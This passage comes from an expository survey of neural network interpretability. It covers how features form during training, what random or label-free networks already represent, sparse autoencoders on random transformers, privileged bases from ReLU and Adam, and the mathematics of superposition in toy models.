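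Their method requires training the network twice. After the first run, they fitted probes to find the direction for each square. They then repeated the run exactly, with the same starting weights and the same order of games, and checked at each step whether each part of the gradient was moving the feature toward its final form. If $R$ is half the squared difference between the feature's current and final values, the influence of one part of the gradient is

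$$I_{\text{part}} = \nabla R \cdot \nabla L_{\text{part}},$$

with a correction for the particular version of gradient descent they used. Training moves the weights against the gradient, so a positive influence means that this part brought the feature closer to its final form. Added up over the whole run, the influences had these 95% confidence intervals:

| Part of the gradient | Useful discs | Useless discs |
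|---|---|---|
| Direct | 2.85 to 12.38 | −4.69 to 2.74 |
| Pre-cached | −1.99 to 0.66 | 0.55 to 3.05 |
| Shared | 4.80 to 12.48 | 2.93 to 9.91 |
| All together | 12.14 to 19.05 | 4.42 to 10.07 |

For useless discs, the direct influence can't be distinguished from zero, as expected if the discs don't help with the next move. The other two parts are positive, and the shared part appears to be the larger of the two. The network learns to track a square because that matters on some turns, and the same weights then track it on every turn. The lack of direct influence also explains why probes recovered useless discs less well than useful ones at every layer, and why the gap grew toward the output.

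These numbers come from a single training run, so the intervals can't show how much the result would vary between runs. To save computation, the researchers measured only the 16 central squares at every fourth move. The pre-cached interval for useless discs barely excludes zero. But a separate experiment supports a role for pre-caching. When the researchers blocked it during training, the network predicted moves worse and probes recovered much less of the board.

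In a small language model trained on children's stories, Rofin and colleagues found that features for grammar, such as parts of speech, formed mostly through the direct part and survived when they blocked pre-caching. This is roughly what one would expect, since grammar helps to predict the very next word. A feature that tracked a token's position in the story did depend on pre-caching in the middle layers. The model also predicted text much worse without pre-caching, with a loss of 3.29 instead of 2.53.

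These results broaden what counts as an indirect incentive. Training can form a feature because it helps at a different output from the nearest one, or on a different input altogether. Something similar must happen in InceptionV1, which also uses the same weights at every position. A curve neuron that forms because it helps the model recognize the rims of clocks will respond just as readily to a curved shadow in the background that is irrelevant to naming the object.

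The wider notion is also harder to refute. Almost any feature helps with some prediction, so people can nearly always find a reason afterwards to call it useful. Measuring the gradient during training is a better test because the result can be zero, as it apparently was for the direct influence on useless discs. But it requires repeating the whole training run, which takes too much computation for large language models. For Gemma 2, a language model from Google, Rofin and colleagues could only remove features from the finished network and compare the effect on the next token with the effect on later ones. This method estimates which incentives act on a feature around the end of training, but it doesn't show which ones created the feature.

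## What images and architecture supply without labels

A curve detector can form without the label "clock" and still help a classifier recognise clocks. Photographs are full of edges and outlines, and even a network with random weights responds more strongly to some shapes than to others. Researchers have measured what images and architecture contribute by training models without labels, training networks on random labels, and studying untrained networks.

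### Edge filters without object names

In 1996, Bruno Olshausen and David Field trained a model to describe small patches of natural images economically. Their method, sparse coding, writes each patch $x$ as a weighted sum of patterns $\phi_i$ from a dictionary. It chooses the patterns and their coefficients $a_i$ to minimise the following quantity, added up over all patches:

$$E = \Big\lVert x - \sum_i a_i\,\phi_i \Big\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i |a_i| .$$

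The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared difference between the patch and its description. The second is a sparsity penalty of strength $\lambda$, which pushes most of the coefficients to or near zero. The absolute value is one of several penalties that have this effect. Every pattern has a fixed length, because otherwise training could shrink the penalty by making the patterns huge and the coefficients tiny. Training alternates between finding the best coefficients for each patch and adjusting the patterns to reduce the remaining error.

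After training, most of the patterns were short edges or stripes, each at its own position and orientation. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, credit this work with explaining the preferences of simple cells in the visual cortex of mammals. The patterns resemble the Gabor filters in InceptionV1's first layer. Pospisil, Pasupathy and Bair (2018), in *'Artiphysiology' reveals V4-like shape tuning in a deep network*, show many similar filters among the 96 in AlexNet's first layer.

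Including edges in the dictionary can lower the penalty. Suppose a patch of 8 by 8 pixels has a bright left half (1) and a dark right half (0). A dictionary of single pixels describes it exactly with 32 coefficients of 1, so the penalty is $32\lambda$. A dictionary that contains this edge as a pattern of length 1 describes it with one coefficient, $\sqrt{32} \approx 5.7$, so the penalty falls to about $5.7\lambda$. Because the dictionary can hold only a limited number of patterns, the most useful ones are those that recur in many patches. Edges recur in natural images because these consist largely of smooth regions, and short stretches of the borders between them are nearly straight. Edges would have no such advantage in patches of random noise.

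Sparse coding therefore shows that edge filters can emerge from images without object labels. It is weaker evidence about how a classifier learns them, because the sparsity penalty is part of the training objective, and InceptionV1's loss had no similar term. A single layer of patterns is also far simpler than a curve detector that responds regardless of which side of the curve is dark.

### Training on random labels

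Another way to remove the object names is to keep the classifier and its loss but give each photograph a random label. A large network can still memorise each photograph's label. The error signal that reaches a hidden neuron then has no consistent relation to what the photographs show, but it still changes the weights.

Suppose, roughly, that a neuron's weights change by $\Delta w = \eta \sum_i s_i x_i$, where the credits $s_i$ are independent random numbers that average zero. The average change is zero, but its covariance is

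$$\mathbb{E}\big[\Delta w\,\Delta w^\top\big] \;\propto\; \mathbb{E}\big[x\,x^\top\big].$$

The weights therefore spread out most along the directions in which the inputs vary most. This sketch ignores ReLU and covers only one step.

In *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?*, Maennel, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2020) proved that the covariance of the first-layer weights has the same principal directions as the covariance of the inputs throughout training, provided that the inputs follow a Gaussian distribution centred on zero and the initial weights favour no direction. By symmetry, flipping the inputs along one principal direction doesn't change their distribution, so it can't change the distribution of the trained weights either. The weights' components along different principal directions must therefore be uncorrelated. The result holds for any number of labels,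 any learning rate and any design of the later layers.

Photographs aren't Gaussian, so the researchers also trained 70 networks on CIFAR-10 with random labels and pooled their first-layer filters. The main patterns of variation among the filters closely resembled those among image patches, although the resemblance was hard to see in any single filter. Training with real labels produced the same resemblance, presumably because a patch a few pixels wide gives almost no information about which object is in the picture.

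The alignment helps a network that is later trained on real labels. Networks first trained on random labels often learned real ones faster, even after Maennel and colleagues rescaled the weights to their original size. In a small network, they replaced the trained filters with new ones drawn from a Gaussian distribution with the same covariance. This recovered almost the whole gain, so the speed-up didn't depend on what any particular filter detected. When they computed starting weights for three convolutional layers from image statistics alone, test accuracy after 100 training steps was 40%, compared with 31% from an ordinary random start. After 1,000 steps, the gap had shrunk to 56% against 53%.

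Training on random labels thus isolates what gradient descent learns from the images alone. In the first layer, this seems to be mostly which pixels vary together. The layer as a whole encodes this information, and many different sets of filters can encode the same information, including sets in which no filter looks like an edge.

The later layers did worse. In some settings their neurons became so specialised to the memorised photographs that many stopped firing when training moved on to a new task, which slowed learning. Making the layers wider reduced the problem.

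### Training without labels

Self-supervised training takes its targets from the images themselves. In SimCLR, the network receives two altered copies of a photograph, with different crops, colours and blurring. Training rewards it for giving the two copies similar outputs and giving other photographs different ones. In another method, RotNet, the network has to identify which of four rotations was applied to a picture. Neither method uses object names, but the researcher's choices still carry information. Changing the colours, for instance, rewards a network for ignoring colour. Maennel and colleagues left such alterations out of their experiments because they considered them a weak form of supervision.

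Bau and colleagues found mostly texture detectors in early self-supervised networks. More recently, in *Learning from Natural Images Untangles Number Sense*, Cho, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied how networks represent quantities. They used pictures of 1 to 30 dots, some white and some black. For each network, they found the main directions in which activations changed with the number of dots, and the main directions in which activations changed with the share of white dots. They then measured the angle between the two sets. A larger angle means that a later layer can read one quantity with less interference from the other.

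Training on object labels widened this angle in all 12 architectures they tested. Five self-supervised methods, published between 2018 and 2021, widened it as well. The researchers also trained linear probes to read the exact number of dots, and the share of white dots in seven bands, from AlexNet's last convolutional layer:

| Training of AlexNet | Number read correctly | Share read correctly |
|---|---|---|
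| None | 21.4% | 69.2% |
| Photographs, object labels | 29.2% | 82.9% |
| Photographs, shuffled labels | 4.9% | 23.9% |
| Photographs, SimCLR | 21.4% | 78.7% |
| Photographs, RotNet | 25.1% | 74.7% |
| Computer-generated patterns, SimCLR | 20.1% | 81.7% |
| Random noise, SimCLR | 5.9% | 27.5% |

Probes decoded the share of white dots better after self-supervised training, but with SimCLR they decoded the exact number no better than from an untrained network. The generated patterns, which contained varied geometric shapes, worked about as well as photographs. Structure in the images seems to matter, but it need not be the structure of real scenes.

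AlexNet did far worse after two kinds of training than it did with random weights. Training on shuffled labels forces a network to tell photographs apart by whatever means it can, and Cho and colleagues tested a late layer, where Maennel and colleagues would expect the damage. A trained network can do worse than an untrained one because random weights pass on a good deal of information about the image, and training can destroy it.

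These results all concern what can be decoded from a whole layer with a probe (claim A, the weakest of the three claims). Cho and colleagues didn't examine whether individual neurons in the self-supervised networks respond to things that people can name.

### Number and face units in untrained networks

Several teams have nonetheless reported selective units in untrained networks. They count each position in each channel as a separate unit, so AlexNet's last convolutional layer, with 256 channels on a 13 by 13 grid, has 43,264 units.

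In *Number-selective units can spontaneously arise in untrained deep neural networks*, Jang, Kim and colleagues (2020) shuffled the weights within each convolutional layer of a trained AlexNet and showed it pictures of dots. Some units still responded selectively to particular numbers. Researchers had earlier found such units in a network trained on objects and taken them as a sign that a sense of number arises from learning to see.

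Zhang and Wu (2020), in *On Numerosity of Deep Neural Networks*, objected to the earlier study's statistics. That study called a unit number-selective if its response differed significantly between numbers ($p < 0.01$) but showed no significant effect of the dots' size, spacing or shape, alone or in combination with number. It used seven pictures for each combination of number and dot style, 336 in all, and 9.6% of the trained network's units passed. Zhang and Wu found that 12.8% passed in a network with random weights. When they retested the trained network with more pictures, only about 2% of its units passed with 20 pictures per combination, and none passed with 80. The count also fell steeply in the random network. But in a network they had trained to count dots, about 60% of the units still passed with 100 pictures per combination.

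Zhang and Wu conclude that the number-selective units were an artefact of small samples. The figures support a slightly different reading, that many units were sensitive to number but also responded to the appearance of the dots. Units that responded to neither would pass this test about 1% of the time, however many pictures the researchers used. A pass rate of 9.6% is well above that, so many units did respond to number. A rate of zero is below it, so practically every unit must also have responded to appearance. A small sample hides the second effect, because the test counts a failure to detect an effect as proof that there is none.

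Training does change such units. In *Spontaneous representation of numerosity zero in a deep neural network*, the untrained units mostly preferred the smallest or largest numbers in the range, which suggests that many of them just respond more as dots are added or taken away. Their responses also varied more than those of trained units. Cho and colleagues found that a simple test can miss the difference. A classifier picking the picture with more dots was right 84.5% of the time using an untrained AlexNet and 85.4% using a trained one. In a second test, the classifier had to pick the picture with the larger share of white dots, in cases where that picture had fewer white dots in total. Accuracy was 49.9% with the untrained network, no better than guessing, and 60.6% with the trained one.

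Face-selective units have been tested more carefully. Baek, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Face detection in untrained deep neural networks*, gave AlexNet random weights 100 times and compared its responses to faces, scrambled faces, hands, horns, flowers and chairs. On average, 250 of the 43,264 units responded significantly more to faces ($p < 0.001$, uncorrected for the number of units tested), compared with about 22 expected by chance. The units were also selective for faces that weren't used to identify them, and they responded less to scrambled faces, which keep the local parts but lose the arrangement. A classifier using only 465 face-selective units could tell faces from other objects nearly as well as one using the whole layer.

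Baek and colleagues also found units selective for objects other than faces. They tested the 1,000 ImageNet categories and found selective units for 39, mostly categories with a simple, distinctive shape, such as the gazania, a daisy-like flower. Each random unit responds most strongly to some arrangement of light and dark, and among tens of thousands of units, a few will respond most strongly to arrangements that resemble a face. Units at different positions in the same channel share weights but differed in selectivity, which suggests to me that a unit's selectivity depends partly on where the parts of a face fall in its window.

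After training on ImageNet, which contains faces but has no label for them, AlexNet had fewer face-selective units than before, and they were less selective. Adding face images to the training set made the remaining units more selective than those in the untrained network, but there were still fewer of them.

### What convolution and ReLU already do

Curves are the case that matters most here, and Pospisil and colleagues tested them in AlexNet with and without training. They showed the network 362 pictures of simple closed shapes, made by rotating 51 outlines, which physiologists had earlier used to study V4, a middle stage of the visual system in monkeys. Many neurons in V4 respond to a certain curvature at a certain place on an outline, such as a sharp point at the upper left. A standard model describes this preference as a product of two bell curves,

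$$g(c, \theta) = \exp\!\Big(\!-\frac{(c-\mu_c)^2}{2\sigma_c^2}\Big)\,\exp\!\Big(\!-\frac{(\theta-\mu_\theta)^2}{2\sigma_\theta^2}\Big),$$

where $c$ is the curvature at a point on the outline and $\theta$ is the direction of that point from the centre of the shape. The researchers fitted the model to every distinct unit and recorded the correlation $r$ between its predictions and the unit's responses.

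In the trained network, the best units reached an $r$ of nearly 0.8, about as high as the best neurons in V4. In the untrained network, only about 14% of units exceeded 0.5, and none came near the top of the trained range. When the researchers shuffled each unit's responses among the shapes, 99% of the correlations fell below 0.07, so the model's flexibility doesn't explain the fits. Random weights therefore give some units a moderate preference for certain outlines, but the strong preferences come from training.

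The larger difference appeared when the shapes moved. One might expect convolution to take care of movement, since it applies the same weights everywhere. If $T_\delta x$ is the image $x$ shifted by $\delta$, then, apart from effects at the borders and of coarser grids,

$$a(p;\ T_\delta x) = a(p - \delta;\ x).$$

The grid of activations shifts along with the image, so a channel that prefers some pattern prefers it everywhere. This holds for any weights, including random ones. But Pospisil and colleagues asked whether a single unit keeps the same preferences as a shape moves within its window. The equation doesn't guarantee this, because moving the shape changes which weights apply to each part of it. When the shapes moved 13 pixels to the left, one trained unit in the second layer responded almost as strongly, but its ranking of the shapes was unrelated to the old one.

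In the trained network, preferences became steadily more stable from layer to layer. In the untrained network, units in the last layers rarely reached the median stability of their trained counterparts. The two networks had the same architecture, so convolution and pooling can't explain the difference by themselves.

ReLU also makes even a random unit respond to some images and not others. After several such layers, units can respond selectively to combinations that no single weighted sum would pick out. Baek and colleagues found that face-selective units made up 0.008% of the first layer of untrained networks and 0.58% of the fifth. The architecture thus gives each channel an arbitrary preference and repeats it across the image.

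Bau and colleagues also dissected an untrained AlexNet. In their scene classifier, object detectors appeared only after about 10,000 training steps, so the initial random weights evidently hadn't supplied them.

### Sparse autoencoders on random language models

The same doubt applies to features carried by directions, which researchers often look for in language models with sparse autoencoders. Heap and colleagues asked whether the usual measures of success can tell a trained language model from a random one. They used Pythia, a family of openly available transformers, in sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. For each size they compared the trained model with three random versions:

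- the model as it was before the first training step
- the trained model with every weight replaced by random numbers, drawn to match the mean and variance of the weight matrix they replaced
- the same, but with the original embeddings, which are the lists of numbers that represent each token at the input

The study also included a control that should fail. This control kept the trained weights but gave each token a new random embedding every time it appeared, so the same word never had the same embedding twice.

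The researchers trained sparse autoencoders on layers throughout each model, using 100 million tokens of text. Each autoencoder learned a dictionary with 64 times as many directions as the layer had dimensions, with 32 active at a time. To score a dictionary, they sampled 100 directions and gave a large language model, Llama 3.1, passages in which each direction was active. Llama wrote a short explanation of what each direction responds to. It was then given passages with certain tokens marked and judged from the explanation whether the marks correctly showed where the direction was active. The score is the probability that Llama rates a correctly marked passage above an incorrectly marked one, so guessing gives 0.5.

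In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped across the layers, while the control stayed near 0.5. The autoencoders also reconstructed the activations of random models about as well as those of trained ones. In the smallest models, the random versions scored noticeably lower. This fits an earlier finding, which Heap and colleagues cite, that the scores distinguished trained from random single-layer transformers.

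#### What the scores miss

A direction can score highly by responding to a single token. "Active on the word *bank*" is a correct explanation and easy to check. A random network can have such a direction because each token still enters as the same list of numbers every time, a consistency that the control removes.

Heap and colleagues therefore measured how widely each direction's activity spreads over different tokens. If a share $q_t$ of its total activation falls on token $t$, the entropy is

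$$H = -\sum_t q_t \log_2 q_t .$$

A direction that responds to only one token has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that responds equally to eight has 3 bits. In trained models the entropy rose through the layers, as expected if later features depend more on context and less on the current word. In random models it was generally lower and didn't rise in the same way.

High entropy alone doesn't show that a direction is meaningful. The control had high entropy in every layer because its directions responded to noise unrelated to the words. The trained model stands out only on both measures together, because its directions have explanations that work and also respond to a range of tokens. Even so, a direction that responds to eight unrelated words could also do well on both measures, and Heap and colleagues offer entropy only as a rough proxy for how abstract a feature is.

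#### Two explanations

Heap and colleagues suggest two reasons why random networks give such orderly results. The first is that the input already has the structure that sparse autoencoders look for. Suppose the embeddings store many features as overlapping directions, only a few of them active at once (an arrangement called superposition). Then an input is $x = Dz + \varepsilon$, where $z$ lists the features, most of them zero, the columns of $D$ are their directions and $\varepsilon$ is noise. A layer of random weights $W$ turns this into

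$$Wx = (WD)\,z + W\varepsilon .$$

The directions have changed, but $z$ is the same sparse list, so an autoencoder may be able to find it again.

The second explanation is that random networks create or strengthen sparse structure themselves. To test this, Heap and colleagues passed artificial data through a small random network with ReLU. Before this step, autoencoders described data built from sparse features much more sparsely than they described Gaussian noise. Afterwards the difference nearly disappeared, because the network's outputs were fairly sparse regardless of the input. Word embeddings also became easier to describe sparsely after passing through a random network. Both effects are therefore possible, and the researchers leave open which one dominates in Pythia.

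They tested one family of models and used one model to write explanations, and they don't claim that sparse autoencoders find nothing in trained models. They point to an earlier study of chess in which autoencoders extracted considerably more meaningful structure from trained transformers than from random ones. They suggest that language may be unusual because individual words are already rare and meaningful, whereas a useful chess concept such as a fork need not be rare. A high average score is still poor evidence that training produced the features, because an untrained network can also get one.

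### What a baseline has to rule out

Before crediting a feature to training, researchers need to know how often an equally thorough search would find it in a random network. If they pick the best of 43,264 units in the trained network, they should pick the best of 43,264 in the random one and test both on new images. The random weights should also match the scale of the trained weights. In Heap and colleagues' experiments, random networks matched in this way resembled the trained model more closely than the model before its first training step did, so comparison with an ordinary untrained network can make the trained one look more distinctive than it is.

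Comparing a trained network with a random one can't separate the effect of the labels from the effect of the images, because the random network has learned from neither. That requires a comparison with networks trained on the same photographs with random labels or no labels. Even this comparison isolates the effect of the labels imperfectly, because random labels damage the later layers and self-supervised methods involve additional design choices.

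*Zoom In* gives seven arguments for curve detectors, but none includes a comparison with an untrained InceptionV1. Some of the tests probably need one, because a fair number of random units in AlexNet moderately prefer certain outlines. The evidence from the grids of weights hardly needs one. Suppose an arc fixes the signs of ten of the 25 weights in a grid. Random signs would produce that arc about once in 1,024 grids, so a search through thousands of grids would turn up a few by chance. But the four curve detectors that the OpenAI team compared each have two such grids, one that excites and one that inhibits, all rotated to match. Random signs would get all eight right about once in $10^{24}$ attempts, which is far too rare to explain by the team's choice of the four cleanest neurons out of ten. Training must have arranged these weights, but the same arcs might form in a network that learned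 from photographs without object names.

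## Why some neurons carry one feature and others several

Ten neurons in block 3b of InceptionV1 each respond to curves of one orientation, but a neuron in a later layer responds to both cats and cars. A layer's activations are a point in a space with one axis per neuron, and the labels don't specify what any axis should represent, so both kinds of neuron need an explanation.

### Rotating a layer

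Single neurons may be no easier to interpret than other directions in a layer. If nearly every direction responded to something people can name, neurons would too, because each neuron is itself a direction. Bau and colleagues treat this as the default assumption in *Network Dissection*, because Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues had reported in 2013 that random combinations of neurons were as interpretable as single neurons.

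They tested the assumption on the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained to classify scenes. Let $f(x)$ be the layer's 256 activations and $g$ the rest of the network, so the output is $g(f(x))$. They replaced the activations with $r = Qf(x)$, where $Q$ is a random rotation. The rotation loses no information, because $g(Q^\top r)$ gives the same output as before. They then scored the 256 rotated directions against their list of labelled concepts, as if the directions were neurons.

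When the researchers rotated the layer fully, the number of different concepts with at least one detector fell by 80%. When they rotated it only part of the way, the number fell less. If all directions were equally interpretable, the rotation would have changed which concepts had detectors, but not how many did.

The squares of a random direction's 256 coefficients add up to 1, so each neuron typically gets a coefficient of about 1/16 and no single neuron's concept stands out. This helps explain why the neuron axes did far better than random ones in the test, but some other set of axes could be better still. In *From superposition to sparse codes*, Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025) describe their earlier work, in which chosen combinations of neurons were on average more interpretable than single neurons. That finding is compatible with the test result because the test used random combinations.

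### Why ReLU favours the neuron axes

The rotation in *Network Dissection* was harmless because it came after the layer had done its work and could be undone before the next one. A rotation before the ReLU isn't harmless. ReLU acts on each neuron separately, so in general

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(Qz) \neq Q\,\mathrm{ReLU}(z).$$

Suppose a layer has to pass on two features, $x_1$ and $x_2$, each either 0 or 1. It can give each feature its own neuron, or it can turn the axes by 45 degrees, so that one neuron computes $(x_1+x_2)/\sqrt2$ and the other $(x_2-x_1)/\sqrt2$. After ReLU, the activations are:

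| Features present | One neuron each | Rotated by 45 degrees |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| First only | (1, 0) | (0.71, 0) |
| Second only | (0, 1) | (0.71, 0.71) |
| Both | (1, 1) | (1.41, 0) |

The next layer starts by taking a weighted sum of the neurons' outputs, so it can read either feature from the aligned neurons with a single weight. It can't read either one exactly from the rotated neurons, because ReLU has cut off the negative value that distinguished the cases. The outputs for "neither", "first only" and "both" now lie at equal steps along a line, so any weighted sum also changes in equal steps. Across those three cases, however, the first feature goes 0, 1, 1 and the second goes 0, 0, 1.

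*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) calls a set of axes privileged if the architecture sets it apart in this way, and reserves the word "neuron" for such axes. A privileged set of axes makes features more likely to line up with neurons, but doesn't guarantee that they will. In the example, the network could add a constant large enough to keep both rotated totals positive. ReLU would then leave both totals unchanged, which would prevent the damage but also make the ReLU useless.

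This partly fills a gap in the theories of gradient descent, several of whose formulas give the same result for a layer and a rotated copy of it.

### Dropout, batch normalization and width

Networks with the same architecture and ReLU end up with different numbers of detectors, so the nonlinearity can't be the whole explanation. Bau and colleagues retrained their scene classifier from three other random starts and got similar numbers each time. They then changed the training conditions one by one.

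Dropout silences randomly chosen neurons at each training step. A network trained without dropout in the fully connected layers near the output had more texture detectors but fewer object detectors. Batch normalization rescales activations during training to keep their average and spread steady. Adding it markedly reduced the number of detectors, although accuracy rose from 50.0% to 50.5%. The researchers suspect that batch normalization evens out the scale of the activations, making it easier for training to rotate the axes.

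That explanation is doubtful. Standard batch normalization rescales each neuron separately, so it depends on the neuron axes just as ReLU does. The effect may also be specific to AlexNet. ResNet-152 uses batch normalization throughout, and it had more unique detectors than the other three architectures in the study. But it is also far deeper, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of normalization.

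To test the effect of width, the researchers removed AlexNet's fully connected layers and tripled the last convolutional layer from 256 neurons to 768. Accuracy fell by only half a percentage point, and the network had many more detectors, covering more concepts. Widening the layer further, to 1,024 and then 2,048 neurons, didn't add many new concepts. Either AlexNet can separate only a limited number of concepts, or only a limited number help it classify scenes.

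### Preferred axes in transformers

By contrast, the residual stream of a transformer has no elementwise nonlinearity. The stream is a running list of activations that each layer reads from and adds its results to, in both cases through weight matrices. If one rotated the whole stream and undid the rotation in every one of those matrices, the network would compute the same function. Features in the stream should therefore be no more likely to line up with its axes than with any other directions.

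Tim Dettmers nevertheless found that a few axes in large transformers carry enormous values, up to 20 times larger than on any other axis. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, reproduced this in a language model with 200 million parameters, where 20 to 60 of the 1,280 axes in a typical layer had such outliers. They also measured kurtosis, which for values $a$ that average zero is

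$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[a^4]}{\mathbb{E}[a^2]^2}.$$

If every feature pointed in a random direction, the activations along each axis would follow a Gaussian distribution, which has a kurtosis of 3. The actual kurtosis was far above 3, and it fell to almost exactly 3 when the researchers measured the same activations along randomly rotated axes.

They then tried to find the cause by elimination. They replaced the transformer's normalization step, which depends slightly on the axes, with a version that doesn't, but this made no difference. Rounding errors weren't responsible either, since rotating the finished model hardly changed its loss. In the most informative experiment, they trained a new model with a fixed random rotation between the stream and the layers. The outliers appeared along the axes the layers used for their calculations, and the stream had a kurtosis of 3. With a different rotation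 at every point where a layer read from or wrote to the stream, the outliers nearly vanished. Both models performed as well as the original, so the preferred axes were a side effect that didn't improve performance.

That left Adam, the training algorithm, as the main suspect. Unlike ordinary gradient descent, Adam divides each weight's step by a running estimate of how large that weight's own gradients have been:

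$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\,\frac{m}{\sqrt{v}},$$

where $m$ is a running average of the gradient and $v$ of its square. Because every weight has its own $v$, the result depends on the axes in which the weights are written. A later post, *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, takes up this suspicion and explains it with a thought experiment. Rotate the parameters, train, and rotate back. Stochastic gradient descent yields the same model as without the rotation, and Adam yields a different one.

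*The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (2026) reports such an experiment on the small problem of reconstructing a matrix from measurements. A general rotation of the axes changed Adam's solution by about a third of its size but left gradient descent's the same to within rounding error. Swapping axes or flipping their signs changed neither solution. On average, Adam did no better in one set of axes than in another, which fits the finding that transformers can work without the outliers.

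Adam can't be the reason for the curve neurons, because Szegedy and colleagues trained InceptionV1 with stochastic gradient descent. ReLU is the more likely cause in that network. The outliers show that training treats some axes differently, but not that those axes correspond to anything a person could name.

It is less clear whether a transformer's axes matter beyond the outliers. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) compared nine copies of a small language model trained from different random starts, and found that their residual streams differed by what looked like a random rotation. But two of its measurements, the size of the rotation and its spectrum, would have been almost the same if the copies had differed only in the order of their axes, so they can't show whether features line up with the axes.

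### Cats, cars and dogs

Even where the architecture favours the neuron axes, many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. The standard example is neuron 4e:55 in InceptionV1, which responds to cat faces, cat legs and car fronts. Feature visualization of this neuron produces separate pictures of whiskered faces, furry legs and shiny car fronts, so Olah and colleagues reject the idea that it detects a subtle property that cats and cars share.

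Other classifiers have such neurons too. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) recounts two that Dreyer and colleagues found in the second-to-last layer of ResNet50, another image classifier. One responded to lipstick and wild boars, and the other to clock faces, combination locks and tall birds that walk on the ground. (Clock faces and combination locks are both round dials, so the second neuron may be less mixed than it sounds, but the birds are hard to explain away.)

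Polysemantic neurons make circuits much harder to interpret. A weight between two curve detectors has one interpretation. But if a neuron that carries five features feeds another that carries five, the weight between them represents 25 possible connections, and nobody can interpret or adjust one without the other 24.

Block 4c of InceptionV1 contains a fairly clean car detector, which responds to windows above and wheels below. The next block has no clean car detector, because the weights spread the car feature over a number of neurons that mostly detect dogs. The network had therefore already separated cars from dogs before the next block combined them, which suggests that the mixing does not result from difficulty in distinguishing the two.

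Olah and colleagues called this superposition and suggested that it saves neurons. Cars and dogs rarely appear at the same place in a photograph, so a later layer can usually use the pattern across all the shared neurons to distinguish them.

### Storing two features in one dimension

The explanation was speculative in 2020. To examine it in a case where they knew all the features, Elhage and colleagues built the toy model of their 2022 paper. Its input is a list of $n$ made-up features. Each is zero with probability $S$, and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The network compresses the list into $m$ hidden values, with $m < n$, and then tries to reconstruct it:

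$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top h + b).$$

Column $W_i$ of the matrix is the direction that stores feature $i$. The loss is the squared error, weighted by the importance $I_i$ of each feature:

$$L = \sum_x \sum_i I_i\,(x_i - x'_i)^2 .$$

Without the ReLU, this loss behaves roughly like

$$\sum_i I_i\big(1 - \lVert W_i\rVert^2\big)^2 \;+\; \sum_{i\neq j} I_j\,(W_j\cdot W_i)^2 .$$

The first sum is the loss from failing to store features, and it is zero when every direction has length 1. The second is interference, the error when one feature's direction overlaps another's, so that feature $i$ makes feature $j$ seem present. In a network without ReLU, the two sums balance so that storing more features than the network has dimensions never lowers the total loss, and the network keeps the $m$ most important features and drops the rest.

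With the ReLU, and with one feature active at full strength, the loss becomes

$$\sum_i I_i\big(1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(\lVert W_i\rVert^2 + b_i)\big)^2 \;+\; \sum_{i\neq j} I_j\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W_j\cdot W_i + b_j)^2 .$$

Interference no longer causes an error if $W_j \cdot W_i$ is negative, because the ReLU sets the false reading to zero. A negative constant $b_j$ can also remove small positive interference.

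The smallest case has two features and one dimension. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey of the subject, solve it exactly for features that are either 0 or 1. Let the features be independent and equally important, each active 5% of the time, and store them with opposite signs, as $h = x_1 - x_2$. The reconstruction is then $\mathrm{ReLU}(h)$ for the first feature and $\mathrm{ReLU}(-h)$ for the second. The squared errors are:

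| Features present | Share of inputs | Store only the first | Opposite signs, no ReLU | Opposite signs, with ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 90.25% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First only | 4.75% | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Second only | 4.75% | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Both | 0.25% | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Average | | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.005 |

The shared dimension fails only when both features are active. They then cancel, so $h$ is zero, and no decoder could tell this input from one with neither feature active. But this happens on only $0.05^2$, or 0.25%, of inputs. On average, sharing the dimension produces a tenth as much error as dedicating it to one feature. Without the ReLU, sharing would produce twice as much error as dedicating it.

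For features that are active with probability $p$, the comparison is between $2p^2$ and $p$, so sharing wins whenever $p$ is below one half. If the second feature has a lower importance $I$, dropping it costs $Ip$ and sharing costs $(1+I)p^2$, so sharing wins only if

$$p < \frac{I}{1+I}.$$

A second feature that is a tenth as important as the first is worth storing only if the features are active less than about 9% of the time. Otherwise, interference harms the first feature more than storing the second helps. Elhage and colleagues found a boundary of this kind in the trained toy models, and the best solution changed abruptly across it.

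#### More features and more dimensions

Networks trained to represent five features in two dimensions stored more of them when the features were zero more often. When the features were always active, a network stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. When features were zero 80% of the time, it stored four, in two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, as the corners of a pentagon. The directions of neighbouring corners have a cosine of 0.31, so their features interfere with each other. The network needs a negative constant to suppress this interference, but the constant also removes weak activations of the right feature.

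Larger layers have room for many more features. A layer of 480 neurons can have only 480 directions at right angles to each other, but two random directions in it typically have a cosine of only about 0.05, so thousands of features could fit if a little interference between them were acceptable. The interference adds up when many features are active together, and with 20 others active it would typically reach about 0.2 of a feature's full strength. Shi and colleagues report a proof that the width has to grow almost as fast as $k^2$ for one fixed set of weighted sums to read any combination of $k$ active features. The number of features that can be active at once is therefore much more limited than the number that can be stored.

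*Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022) describes the same trade-off as a budget. Feature $i$ takes up a share

$$C_i = \frac{\lVert W_i\rVert^4}{\sum_j (W_i\cdot W_j)^2}$$

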